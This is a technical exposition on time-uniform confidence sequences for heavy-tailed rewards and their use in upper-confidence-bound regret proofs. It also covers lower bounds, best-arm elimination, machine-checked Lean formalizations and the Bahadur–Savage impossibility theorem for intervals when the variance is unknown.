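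Another fix is to count pulls instead of rounds. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) treats the errors from successive pulls of one arm as martingale differences. For rewards between 0 and 1, the total variance proxy is then N_i(t)/4. From here on, n again counts the pulls of one arm, and "the past" means everything the learner knew before the n-th pull.

### Ville's inequality and the method of mixtures

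A gambler's wealth in a series of fair or unfavourable games is a supermartingale, because its expected next value is at most its current value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a supermartingale M_n is never negative and starts at 1, then

P(M_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

Markov's inequality gives the same bound at a single n. To extend it to all n, we can suppose the gambler stops playing once their wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping cannot make the games favourable, so the expected wealth at any time n is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wealth has reached 1/δ by time n is at most δ. Letting n go to infinity gives the same bound on the probability that it ever does.

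For sub-Gaussian rewards with proxy v, the right process is

M_n(λ) = exp(λS_n − λ²vn/2), with M_0(λ) = 1.

Each new reward multiplies it by exp(λ(X_n − μ) − λ²v/2). The sub-Gaussian condition, applied conditionally on the past, says that the expectation of this factor is at most 1, so M_n(λ) is a non-negative supermartingale for every λ. Ville's inequality then gives, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

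S_n/n < log(1/δ)/(λn) + λv/2 for every n.

The best λ for a given count n₀ is √(2 log(1/δ)/(vn₀)). The bound at n₀ is then √(2v log(1/δ)/n₀), which is exactly the fixed-n radius, so covering all other counts does not widen the bound at n₀. At other counts the bound is looser than the fixed-n radius, and it never falls below λv/2, however large n gets. If a learner tunes λ for 1,000 pulls at two-sided δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.086 at 1,000 pulls and 0.043 at 100,000, where a fixed-n interval would have a radius of 0.0086.

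The method of mixtures avoids committing to one λ. A gambler who divides the starting stake among many strategies still faces unfavourable games, and in the same way a weighted average of non-negative supermartingales is a non-negative supermartingale. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states this for general families of such processes. Herbert Robbins's normal mixture weights λ by a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance 1/v. The exponent is quadratic in λ, so the integral has a closed form:

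∫ M_n(λ) √(v/(2π)) exp(−λ²v/2) dλ = (n + 1)^(−1/2) · exp(S_n²/(2v(n + 1))).

By Ville's inequality, the right side stays below 1/δ for all n with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for S_n and dividing by n gives

|μ̂ − μ| < √(v(n + 1) log((n + 1)/δ²))/n for every n.

These intervals form a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the mean. Equivalently, the interval at any stopping time contains the mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where a stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data seen so far. If a learner with K arms gives each arm's sequence an error probability of δ/K, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's interval contains that arm's mean at every round.

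At n = 1,000, v = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.114. Wang and Ramdas quote a slightly wider form, with 4(n + 1) in place of n + 1 inside the logarithm, which is equivalent to replacing δ with δ/2. Its radius is about 0.120. The fixed-n interval has a radius of 0.086, so an interval valid at all counts simultaneously is about 40 percent wider in Wang and Ramdas's form and about a third wider in the narrower form. After a million pulls, the narrower form is still only 1.64 times as wide as a fixed-n interval.

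Allowing the algorithm to choose the sample size widens the confidence radius less at the error probabilities used in regret proofs. At δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000, the mixture's radius is 0.186, which is 9 percent larger than the fixed-n radius of 0.170. The plain union bound gives 0.238.

The mixture's radius shrinks like √(log n/n), while the law of the iterated logarithm would allow √(log log n/n). *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) attains the faster rate and describes its sequences as time-uniform extensions of Chernoff's method. One way to reach this rate is stitching, which uses a different λ for each geometric block of counts. No confidence sequence centred on the sample mean can shrink at a faster rate, because the true mean would then fall outside the interval infinitely often, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

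The method also works for sub-exponential rewards, for which the condition on the moment generating function holds only near λ = 0. *Time-uniform concentration bounds for iterative algorithms* (2025) uses such a process to bound a sum with exponential tails at all times up to T.

### Confidence sequences under finite variance

If the rewards are only assumed to have finite variance, exp(λS_n) may have an infinite expectation, so the process M_n(λ) cannot be used. Wang and Ramdas instead construct confidence sequences by assuming that, given the past, each reward has mean μ and variance at most σ². The learner has to know σ².

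Their simplest sequence uses an inequality that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965. For any martingale R_n with R_0 = 0, let V_n be the sum of its conditional variances. Then for all positive a and b,

P(R_n ≥ a + bV_n for some n) ≤ 1/(ab + 1).

This is a version of Chebyshev's inequality for all counts at once. To use it, the learner gives the s-th reward a positive weight λ_s, which may depend on earlier rewards but not on the reward itself. Applying the inequality to the weighted errors and to their negatives gives a confidence sequence around the weighted average Σλ_s X_s/Σλ_s, with radius

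(2/δ − 1 + σ² Σλ_s²)/Σλ_s.

With the recommended weights λ_s = √((2/δ − 1)/(σ²s)), the radius is of order σ log n/√(δn), so it shrinks almost as fast in n as Chebyshev's radius. At n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.86, compared with 141 for the union bound over Chebyshev intervals. But the dependence on δ is still polynomial, because a weighted average of heavy-tailed rewards is also heavy-tailed. With the same n and σ but δ = 10⁻⁶, the radius is 194, which is too wide for a UCB proof that uses very small error probabilities.

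The Catoni-style sequence does have the right dependence on δ. It uses the same supermartingale as Catoni's estimator, but with a weight λ_s for each reward in place of the single scale α. This is the product of the factors exp(ψ(λ_s(X_s − μ)) − λ_s²σ²/2), where ψ is Catoni's influence function. Replacing ψ with −ψ gives a matching process for errors in the other direction. Applying Ville's inequality to each with δ/2, the confidence set after n pulls contains every candidate value m for which

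|Σ_s ψ(λ_s(X_s − m))| ≤ σ² Σ_s λ_s²/2 + log(2/δ).

The sum on the left never increases with m, so the set is an interval. As with Catoni's estimator, the learner finds the endpoints by bisection and has to store every reward. But it no longer needs to choose a scale for a specific sample size, because the weights λ_s shrink roughly like 1/√s as rewards arrive.

If the rewards are Gaussian with σ = 1, the radius of the Catoni-style sequence at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is about 0.12 to 0.13, close to the sub-Gaussian mixture's 0.120. In Wang and Ramdas's experiments with Gaussian rewards at n = 250, the Catoni-style sequence was practically indistinguishable from a sub-Gaussian sequence with the same weights. Of these two, only the Catoni-style sequence is valid under finite variance alone. In 2,000 runs with the heavy-tailed Student's t rewards, it missed the true mean at least once in fewer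 than 5 percent of runs.

The table compares the radii at n = 1,000 when v = 1 or σ = 1, with δ = 0.05.

| Method | Assumption given the past | Valid at | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound | Sub-Gaussian | One fixed n | 0.086 |
| Exponential bound with union bound | Sub-Gaussian | Every n | 0.187 |
| Normal mixture | Sub-Gaussian | Every n | 0.114 or 0.120 |
| Chebyshev | Finite variance | One fixed n | 0.141 |
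| Chebyshev with union bound | Finite variance | Every n | 141 |
| Dubins–Savage | Finite variance | Every n | 0.86 |
| Catoni | Finite variance | One fixed n | 0.086 |
| Catoni with union bound | Finite variance | Every n | 0.190 |
| Catoni-style sequence | Finite variance | Every n | 0.12–0.13 |

With weights of order 1/√(s log s), the Catoni-style interval has width of order log log n · √(log n/n), and the width grows like log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. Stitching improves these rates to √(log log n/n) and √(log(1/δ)), which match the best possible rates. The widths are random, so their guarantees hold only with high probability. The stitched version's width bound has a constant of about 30, and Wang and Ramdas found no benefit from stitching in samples of up to 10,000.

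Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance*, study how narrow an interval built from the same weighted sum can be. For weights of order 1/√s, the unstitched sequence has width of order log n/√n. Their lower bound is smaller, of order √(log n · log log log n)/√n, so there may be room for improvement. They also extend both kinds of sequence to rewards with only a finite moment of order 1 + ε. As δ shrinks, the Dubins–Savage radius then grows like δ^(−1/(1+ε)) and the Catoni-style radius like log(1/δ).

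Wang and Ramdas show that replacing exp(ψ(x)) with its upper bound 1 + x + x²/2 gives a larger process that is still a supermartingale, and so a smaller confidence set. But the larger process is not monotone in m, which makes the set's endpoints hard to compute, so it is more useful for testing one candidate mean. *Optimal e-value testing for properly constrained hypotheses* (2024) studies the problem as a betting game in which the learner knows that E X² is at most 1, and derives a confidence sequence from the winnings. In one bandit application, *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) combines Catoni's estimator with confidence sequences to detect when an arm's mean has changed.

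### Advances in 2025 and 2026

The law of the iterated logarithm needs only a finite variance, but earlier finite-sample versions generally required a moment generating function. *Concentration inequalities for strong laws and laws of the iterated logarithm* (Ruf and Waudby-Smith, 2025) proves a finite-sample version for the ordinary sample mean that assumes only finite variance. It bounds the probability that the error ever exceeds a radius of order σ√(log log n/n) once the sample size n reaches a starting value m.

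This is consistent with the sample mean's poor worst-case behaviour because the probability bound includes the part of the second moment that comes from large rewards. That part vanishes as m grows, but at a rate that depends on the distribution, so a learner who knows only σ² cannot tell when it has become small. The bound also has large constants. One term is at least 262/m, so the result cannot guarantee 95 percent coverage with fewer than 5,240 pulls, or an error probability of 10⁻⁶ with fewer than 262 million.

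In October 2026, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, published sequences whose radius, divided by σ√(2 log log n/n), tends to 1. Here σ² is the true variance, which the learner does not know. It needs either a sub-Gaussian proxy or a bound on some central moment of order p above 2. In the moment version, the supermartingale is

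exp(λS_n − (λ²/2) Σ_s (X_s − μ)² − κn|λ|^q),

where q is the smaller of p and 3, and κ depends on the known moment bound. The observed squared errors replace the variance bound, and the last term pays for the error this introduces. As n grows, the useful values of λ shrink, and |λ|^q becomes negligible next to λ² because q is greater than 2. With only a finite variance, q would be 2 and the last term would never become negligible. The Catoni-style sequence therefore remains the relevant one when the learner knows only σ².

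Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada compared their sub-Gaussian version with the normal mixture on Gaussian rewards. When the true standard deviation was half of √v, their intervals were 28 to 36 percent narrower at n = 1,000 and 47 to 52 percent narrower at n = 10,000. When it equalled √v, their intervals were about as wide as the normal mixture's at n = 1,000 and 5 to 15 percent narrower at n = 10,000. At n = 100 their intervals were generally wider, by up to 30 percent. When the proxy was exact, the normal mixture at the 95 percent level missed the mean at some point in 61 of 2,000 runs of 10,000 draws, and theirs did in 15, so both were conservative.

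### Independence or conditional moments

Every bound in the table holds without independent rewards, as long as each reward, given the past, has the same mean μ and satisfies the stated tail or variance condition. The distribution can otherwise change from one pull to the next, even in response to earlier rewards. Chebyshev's inequality requires slightly less, since its proof uses only that the errors are uncorrelated. Azuma–Hoeffding and Freedman also require only conditional assumptions.

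The argument that uses a row of pre-drawn rewards assumes independent draws, and so does the proof for median of means, which treats the blocks as independent. A union bound over counts can still work without independence if the bound at each fixed count holds conditionally. Ruf and Waudby-Smith require independent rewards from one distribution. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada's sequences need only conditional assumptions for coverage. The result for their limiting width also requires the average conditional variance to converge in the sub-Gaussian case, and independent rewards from one distribution in the moment case.

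## The regret proof for upper confidence bound algorithms

The regret proof for UCB uses probability theory only to bound the error of each arm's estimate at every pull count, and the rest is arithmetic. The version below assumes a known horizon T and rewards with a known variance proxy v, and sets δ = 1/T². It follows the structure of the proof in Lattimore and Szepesvári, which goes back to work by Peter Auer and colleagues in 2002.

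The learner first pulls every arm once. In each later round it chooses the arm with the largest index μ̂_i + r(N_i), where N_i is the arm's pull count so far and

r(n) = √(2v log(1/δ)/n) = √(4v log T/n).

The index is a deliberately optimistic estimate of the arm's mean. Lattimore and Szepesvári compare the learner to a traveller who assumes that the unfamiliar local food may be superb and orders it. If the guess is too high, the traveller finds out by eating the meal and can correct it.

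### The proof, line by line

Let arm 1 be the best arm, and let i be another arm, with gap Δ. As in the argument about pre-drawn rewards, let μ̂_{i,n} be the average of the first n entries in arm i's row.

1. For a fixed n, the event μ̂_{1,n} + r(n) < μ* has probability at most δ, and so does the event μ̂_{i,n} − r(n) > μ_i. *This line uses the tail assumption.*
2. Let the good event be that neither of these happens for any n from 1 to T. There are 2T ways for it to fail, so by the union bound it fails with probability at most 2Tδ = 2/T.
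3. Suppose the good event holds and the learner chooses arm i when that arm already has n pulls. Arm i then has the largest index, so μ* ≤ μ̂_1 + r(N_1) ≤ μ̂_{i,n} + r(n) ≤ μ_i + 2r(n).
4. Subtracting μ_i gives Δ ≤ 2r(n). The learner therefore chooses arm i only while twice its radius is at least its gap.
5. Putting in the formula for r(n) and solving for n gives n ≤ 16v log T/Δ². *This line uses the tail assumption again, because the assumption determined the radius.*
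6. Here n is the count just before a pull, so on the good event N_i(T) ≤ 16v log T/Δ² + 1.
7. If the good event fails, arm i still gets at most T pulls. This adds at most T × 2/T = 2 to the expectation, so E N_i(T) ≤ 16v log T/Δ² + 3.
8. Multiplying by the gap and summing over the suboptimal arms gives

R_T ≤ Σ_i (16v log T/Δ_i + 3Δ_i).

With v = 1, each suboptimal arm contributes at most 16 log T/Δ + 3Δ.

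The proof uses the tail assumption in line 1 to make the confidence intervals valid and in line 5 to make them narrow. Under finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a radius that satisfies line 1 but is too large to be useful in line 5. Mistakenly using Hoeffding's inequality with the variance in place of the variance proxy gives a radius small enough for line 5, but line 1 is then false.

The best arm's radius appears in line 3 and then drops out, so its interval must be valid but need not be narrow. Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this with an exercise in which every arm has its own known proxy and the regret bound contains only the proxies of the suboptimal arms. A wide interval for a noisy best arm does not add regret, because a high index on that arm only leads to more pulls of it.

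Nor does line 1 need independent rewards, because the conditional version of the sub-Gaussian assumption is enough.

### Two arms with a gap of 0.2

With two arms, Δ = 0.2, T = 10,000 and v = 1, log T is about 9.21 and the bound is 16 × 9.21/0.2 + 0.6, or about 737. Pulling the wrong arm in every round gives a regret of TΔ = 2,000, so any bound above 2,000 is vacuous. With this gap, the UCB bound first drops below the trivial bound TΔ at about 3,200 rounds.

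A learner who knows the gap can do much better. For the test that pulls each arm m times and then commits, Lattimore and Szepesvári take m = (4/Δ²) log(TΔ²/4), rounded up, and bound the regret by

Δ + (4/Δ)(1 + log(TΔ²/4)).

Here m is 461 and the bound is 112. But in practice the gap is almost never known, and if m can depend only on T, the worst-case regret of this test grows like T^(2/3). In simulations with two Gaussian arms and 1,000 rounds, Lattimore and Szepesvári found that the test beat UCB by a fairly small margin when they tuned m to each gap. For any fixed m, UCB was far better when the gap was large.

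The term log T/Δ becomes enormous as the gap shrinks, which overstates the damage, because an arm with a tiny gap costs little per pull. A bound without gaps comes from splitting the arms at some cut-off g. Arms with gaps below g cost at most Tg between them, since there are only T rounds. Each of the others costs at most 16 log T/g + 3Δ_i. The choice g = 4√(K log T/T) balances the two parts and gives

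R_T ≤ 8√(KT log T) + 3 Σ_i Δ_i.

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the proof gives its weakest guarantee when the gap is about 0.12, where the trivial bound and the UCB bound on regret are both roughly 1,214. Since √(T log T) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero whatever the gaps are, which is why Chen and colleagues call UCB a no-regret algorithm. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT) on all bandits with proxy 1, and Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a more complicated version of UCB that removes the logarithm from the bound.

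### Robust UCB

Lines 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 make no reference to the sample mean. Any other estimator can take its place, provided that on each side its error exceeds

r(n) = √(cσ² log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at most δ, for some known c. With δ = 1/T², line 5 becomes n ≤ 8cσ² log T/Δ², and the regret is at most

Σ_i (8cσ² log T/Δ_i + 3Δ_i).

This is the robust UCB algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues. Its regret bound reduces to the theorem above when c = 2 and σ² is the sub-Gaussian variance proxy. With a robust mean estimator, the algorithm needs only a known upper bound σ² on the variance.

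Catoni's radius has a slightly different form, σ√(2 log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ))), and is infinite until n exceeds 4 log T. The learner treats the index as infinite until then, so it first pulls each arm 37 times in the example. Solving 2r(n) ≥ Δ gives n ≤ 16σ² log T/Δ² + 4 log T, so this radius adds only 4 log T pulls per arm to the bound.

The table applies the proof to the same two arms, with σ² = 1. The trivial upper bounds are 10,000 pulls and a regret of 2,000.

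| Estimator | Tail assumption | Pulls of the worse arm allowed by line 5 | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | Sub-Gaussian, v = 1 | 3,684 | 737 |
| Catoni | Variance at most 1 | 3,721 | 745 |
| Truncated mean (c = 16) | Raw second moment at most 1 | 29,500 | 5,900, vacuous |
| Median of means (c = 32) | Variance at most 1 | 58,900 | 11,800, vacuous |
| Sample mean, Chebyshev's radius | Variance at most 1 | 10 billion | Vacuous |

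Catoni's estimator gives about 1 percent more regret under finite variance than the sample mean gives under the sub-Gaussian assumption. The exactly optimal estimator of van Parys and Zwart would reduce the regret to about 741.

Median of means also gives a guarantee of the right order, but its constant is so large that the guarantee is vacuous until about 72,000 rounds. Most of that constant comes from the method of proof, but it still matters in practice because the learner uses it to compute the confidence radius. A radius four times as wide as necessary makes the algorithm keep exploring for longer.

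Chebyshev's radius fails for a different reason, and a larger δ doesn't fix it. For a general δ, line 5 allows 4σ²/(δΔ²) pulls, and the best arm's T intervals alone add T²δ to the expected count in line 7. These terms sum to at least 4σT/Δ, which is more than T unless the gap is at least four standard deviations. The union bound is part of the problem. The Dubins–Savage sequence covers all counts at once, so a learner that uses it can take δ of order 1/√T, and the same proof then gives regret of order σ²√T (log T)²/Δ, which is sublinear but still far from logarithmic.

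The constants in Bubeck and colleagues' 2012 preprint do not follow from their horizon-free choice of δ = t⁻². At the pull threshold they state, the radius equals the gap, while the argument needs it to be half the gap. With finite variance, this makes the threshold too small by a factor of four. The failure probabilities in round t also add up to 2/t, where the proof has 2/t³. These sum to about 2 log T over the whole run instead of a constant. With both points corrected, the expected number of pulls is at most

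8cσ² log T/Δ² + 2 log T + 3.

The regret has the claimed order, and in the example, not knowing the horizon adds less than 4 to the bound.

The remaining problem is computation, because the learner has to recompute Catoni's estimate whenever a reward arrives or δ changes. A variant of UCB in Lattimore and Szepesvári's exercises reduces the number of times the learner computes each arm's estimate from T to about log₂ T. After choosing an arm, the learner keeps pulling it until its count has doubled, and only then computes new indices. Line 4 still applies to the count at the start of each such run, so the doubling at most doubles the number of pulls.

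Bubeck and colleagues also run the proof for heavy-tailed rewards with E|X − μ|^(1+ε) ≤ M and a known M, where the radius is M^(1/(1+ε)) (c log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). Line 5 becomes

n ≤ 2c log T · M^(1/ε) · (2/Δ)^((1+ε)/ε),

and each suboptimal arm contributes at most 4c(2M/Δ)^(1/ε) log T + 3Δ to the regret. The dependence on T is still logarithmic, while the dependence on the gap is worse. Halving the gap doubles the main term when ε = 1, quadruples it when ε = 1/2, and multiplies it by 1,024 when ε = 0.1.

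Bubeck and colleagues recall from earlier work that the sample mean also gives logarithmic regret for sub-exponential rewards, but the bound's dependence on the gap gets worse as the tails get heavier. Robust UCB avoids this loss.

### Why no algorithm does much better

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic regret is the best possible, and their argument identifies the constant. It measures how hard it is to tell two reward distributions apart with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

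KL(P, Q) = E_P log(p(X)/q(X)),

where p and q are the densities (or probabilities) of P and Q. This is the average evidence for P against Q in one reward drawn from P.

Suppose arm i has distribution ν_i with mean below μ*. Among all distributions that the assumption allows, consider those with mean above μ*. If one of them were the truth, arm i would be the best arm. The quantity

KL_inf(ν_i, μ*) = inf {KL(ν_i, ν′) : ν′ allowed, mean of ν′ above μ*}

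measures how closely such a distribution can imitate ν_i. The lower bound, in the general form that later authors gave it, is

lim inf E N_i(T)/log T ≥ 1/KL_inf(ν_i, μ*).

The lower bound on regret applies to every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every bandit the assumption allows. A condition like this is necessary because an algorithm that always pulls arm 3 has no regret when arm 3 is best.

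If the learner pulls arm i only n times, the likelihood of the data it sees under ν′ is about exp(−n KL(ν_i, ν′)) times their likelihood under ν_i. Suppose n is at most (1 − a) log T/KL(ν_i, ν′) for some positive a. Then the same data occur under ν′ with probability around T^(−(1−a)), and the learner again pulls arm i as rarely. But arm i is the best arm under ν′, so pulling it this rarely leads to regret of order T. The expected regret under ν′ is therefore of order T^a, which the condition on the algorithm rules out.

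For Gaussian rewards with known variance σ², KL_inf is Δ²/(2σ²), and the regret per arm is at least about 2σ² log T/Δ. In the running example this lower bound is 92, an eighth of the upper bound for UCB. A finer choice of δ removes the factor of eight as T grows, and Lattimore and Szepesvári report that UCB with such a choice outperforms even the optimally tuned test-and-commit rule in their simulations.

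KL_inf depends on the assumption as well as on the arm, because a weaker assumption allows more alternative distributions with a higher mean. If an arm always pays the same amount but the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ², the learner can't rule out that the arm pays a much larger amount with probability Δ²/(σ² + Δ²), which is enough to raise the mean by Δ while keeping the variance at σ². The divergence is log(1 + Δ²/σ²). With Δ = 0.2, σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the leading term of the lower bound is about 235 pulls, even though the arm's rewards never vary. If the learner has no bound on the variance, an alternative distribution can get its higher mean from an arbitrarily rare reward. KL_inf is then zero and logarithmic regret is impossible, as discussed in the next section.

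Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust UCB's dependence on the gap is unavoidable when rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + ε. They use two arms whose rewards are rarely 1/γ and otherwise 0, with γ = (2Δ)^(1/ε). The better arm gives 1/γ with probability q = γ^(1+ε), and the worse arm does so with probability q/2. The means are 2Δ and Δ, so the gap is Δ, and the raw moment of order 1 + ε is at most 1 for both arms.

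The learner has to tell a rare event from one half as common, and most pulls give no useful information. The divergence between the two arms is at most q/(4(1 − q)). Dividing Δ log T by it gives a regret of at least

2(1 − q) log T/(2Δ)^(1/ε)

to leading order, which is of order Δ^(−1/ε) log T. When the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.02, this lower bound grows about 12-fold for ε = 1 and 107-fold for ε = 1/2.

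At ε = 1 the lower bound is of order log T/Δ, the same as for bounded rewards. Lighter tails therefore don't improve the order of regret for a learner with a known variance bound, though they may improve the constant. Bubeck and colleagues point out that for bounded rewards, KL-UCB, which builds its index from the divergence itself, is never worse than robust UCB.

The bounds without gaps get worse in a similar way. When M is known, robust UCB has regret of order T^(1/(1+ε)) (K log T)^(ε/(1+ε)), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. For two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 1,400 when ε = 1 and about 12,600 when ε = 1/2.

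### Certifying the best arm by elimination

In best-arm identification, the learner only has to name the best arm with error probability at most δ, and the rewards collected along the way don't matter. The same intervals solve this problem. The learner gives each of the K arms a confidence sequence with error probability δ/K. It pulls every remaining arm once in each pass, and drops an arm as soon as the upper end of its interval lies below the lower end of some other arm's. When one arm is left, the learner reports it.

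As long as all the confidence sequences hold, the best arm's upper end is at least μ* and no other arm's lower end is above μ*, so the learner never drops the best arm. Arm i's upper end is at most μ_i + 2r(n), and the best arm's lower end is at least μ* − 2r(n), so the learner drops arm i once 4r(n) < Δ_i. For UCB, 2r(n) < Δ_i was enough, which takes a quarter as many pulls with the same formula for r(n). For two arms with Δ = 0.2, v = 1 and δ = 0.05, the normal mixture guarantees a decision after about 6,460 pulls of each arm.

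The guaranteed number falls to about 2,800 pulls of each arm if the learner compares the arms directly. Both arms have been pulled equally often, so the learner can pair their rewards and run one confidence sequence on the differences, which have proxy 2v.

Lattimore and Szepesvári give a version that works in phases and avoids confidence sequences. In phase ℓ, the learner pulls each remaining arm a preset number of times, averages only that phase's rewards, and drops any arm whose average is more than 2^(−ℓ) below the highest. Each estimate has a fixed sample size, so a fixed-n bound is enough, and robust estimators work unchanged. With suitable phase lengths, the regret is again of order log T/Δ per arm.

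Here the user chooses the error probability δ, perhaps 0.05, instead of setting it to 1/T². Even the sample mean with Chebyshev's inequality is then usable under finite variance, although the number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ).

### One condition behind many proofs

Rajeev Agrawal noticed in 1995 that an analysis of UCB needs only a suitable sequence of upper confidence bounds on the unknown means. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, turns this into a general theorem. Its one probabilistic condition is that, with high probability, each arm's estimate stays within

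√(2σ_i² log(1/δ)/n) + c₁ log(1/δ)/n

of its mean for every n up to T. Two short lemmas without any probability in them do the rest. The first gives the count after which an arm's radius is below a quarter of its gap. By the second, any later pull of that arm implies that some estimate is off by at least a quarter of the gap. The theorem covers ordinary UCB, a version for bounded rewards that estimates the variance, and linear and Gaussian-process versions with finitely many arms.

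The second lemma does not quite support the theorem. The proof assumes that the best arm's estimate cannot be off by Δ/4 on the good event, but the best arm may have few pulls, and its radius can then be much larger than Δ/4. The chain of inequalities in line 3 repairs the argument because it requires only that the best arm's index be at least μ*. The constants are also loose: with σ_i² = 1, the theorem allows 128 log(KT)/Δ² pulls, or about 31,700 in the running example. The theorem therefore establishes only the order of the regret.

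Krishnamurthy lists heavy-tailed bandits among the examples. The condition holds for robust estimators when a bound on the variance is known. When the variance is infinite, the radius shrinks more slowly, and the first lemma has to use that slower rate. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial bandits, bounds that don't depend on gaps, or contextual bandits whose gaps change from round to round.

Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that optimism can fail when pulling an arm reveals nothing about that arm's own value, and that it can waste pulls when one arm carries information about another. An optimistic learner never chooses an arm already known to be bad, even if that arm is the most informative.

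### Proofs that a computer can check

The slips in the 2012 constants and in the second lemma above are easy to miss because they don't change the order of the regret. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, by Degenne and Rauber, formalizes regret bounds for UCB and the test-and-commit rule with sub-Gaussian rewards in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The project also contains general definitions of a learning algorithm and its environment, a proof that the probability space on which they interact exists, and the basic relations between pull counts, gaps and regret.

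Much of the work of formalizing the proof goes into steps that a textbook covers in a sentence. In the proof above, we imagine that every reward was drawn in advance. LeanBandits, the plan from which the formal proofs were developed, states this step as a lemma that an arm's pull count and total reward have the same joint distribution in the real interaction as in a table of pre-drawn rewards. A second lemma bounds the probability of any event about that pair by a sum over the possible counts, which is the union bound of line 2. Extending the formal proof to median of means would require proving line 1 for that estimator and changing the constant in line 5.

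The project has since grown into a library called Lean Machine Learning, which presents the two bandit bounds as its first proof of concept. According to its *Roadmap*, the library is in early development, with the core framework and initial bandit results in place. The first-year plan includes more concentration inequalities and bandit theory, and a demonstration in which an AI system formalises a paper. Markov decision processes are planned for the second year.

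Others have worked separately on similar proofs. In *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL*, Faber (2025) verifies UCB in a different proof checker, Isabelle. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026), a materials-science paper, includes a Lean proof of a regret bound for a linear bandit algorithm. That proof has no unfinished steps, but it assumes 12 standard facts about matrices as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain these facts.

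AI systems now write some of these proofs. For *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial $m$-Set Bandits* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version, and separate instances of the same model assessed whether it matched the paper. The second check is necessary because Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the paper's. For a regret bound, a reader would want to check that the definition of sub-Gaussian uses the intended constant and that the theorem allows the learner to choose its arms adaptively. The library's developers hope that shared definitions, checked by people, will reduce this risk.

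## When the variance is unknown

Robust UCB needs a bound on the variance to compute its confidence radius, and the learner often has none. Without a bound, the learner can still estimate the mean well, but in general it cannot compute how far the estimate may be from the true mean.

### An estimate without an error bar

With 1,000 rewards and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error of median of means is at most 0.67σ, whatever σ is. Suppose the estimate is 5. If σ = 1, the mean lies between 4.3 and 5.7, and if σ = 100, it lies between −62 and 72. A learner who does not know σ cannot tell which interval applies.

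Some algorithms need only an estimate of each arm's mean. For example, a test that pulls every arm equally often and then commits to the arm with the highest estimate never uses a confidence radius. UCB needs a radius because it compares arms with different numbers of pulls.

Replacing σ² with the sample variance works for Gaussian rewards, but according to *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), it does not always give a valid interval. Consider a reward that equals 0.00001 except for a loss of 0.99999 with probability one in 100,000. Its mean is exactly zero. With probability 0.99, a sample of 1,000 contains no loss, so the sample variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point that is not the mean. Making the loss rarer brings the failure probability as close to 1 as we like. Romano (2004), in *On Non-parametric Testing,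 the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems*, reaches the same conclusion about the classical t-test, whose worst-case probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is 1 at every sample size in most nonparametric models.

### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

No other formula solves this problem. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) considered any class of distributions with three properties: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. The class of all distributions with finite variance has these properties, as does the class of all bounded distributions if the learner doesn't know the bounds.

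If an interval contains the mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in such a class, then under each of these distributions it also contains any given number m with probability at least 1 − δ, however far m is from the mean. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the upper end of the interval must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. An interval that is always finite therefore has a worst-case probability of zero of containing the mean. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the theorem to show that, without other assumptions about the distribution, finite confidence intervals for a regression function (the mean outcome given the inputs) are possible only when outcomes are bounded.

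The proof hides a rare large value from the sample. Take a distribution F with mean μ, and let G be the distribution that draws from F with probability 1 − p and otherwise pays

h = μ + (m − μ)/p.

The mean of G is m. With probability (1 − p)^n, a sample of n rewards from G does not contain h, and it then has the same distribution as a sample from F. The interval must contain m with probability at least 1 − δ under G, so under F it contains m with probability at least 1 − δ/(1 − p)^n. Letting p go to zero gives the theorem.

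For example, let F be a standard Gaussian and m = 1. With p = 10⁻⁷, the rare reward is 10 million, and a sample of 1,000 misses it with probability 0.9999. The variance of G is finite, at about 10 million.

Letting the learner decide when to stop sampling doesn't help, because the theorem also covers sequential procedures (Chen, 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). The same notes show that no statistic gives a valid upper confidence bound on the variance itself. Data can reveal that the variance is large, but they can't rule out a rare value that would make it larger.

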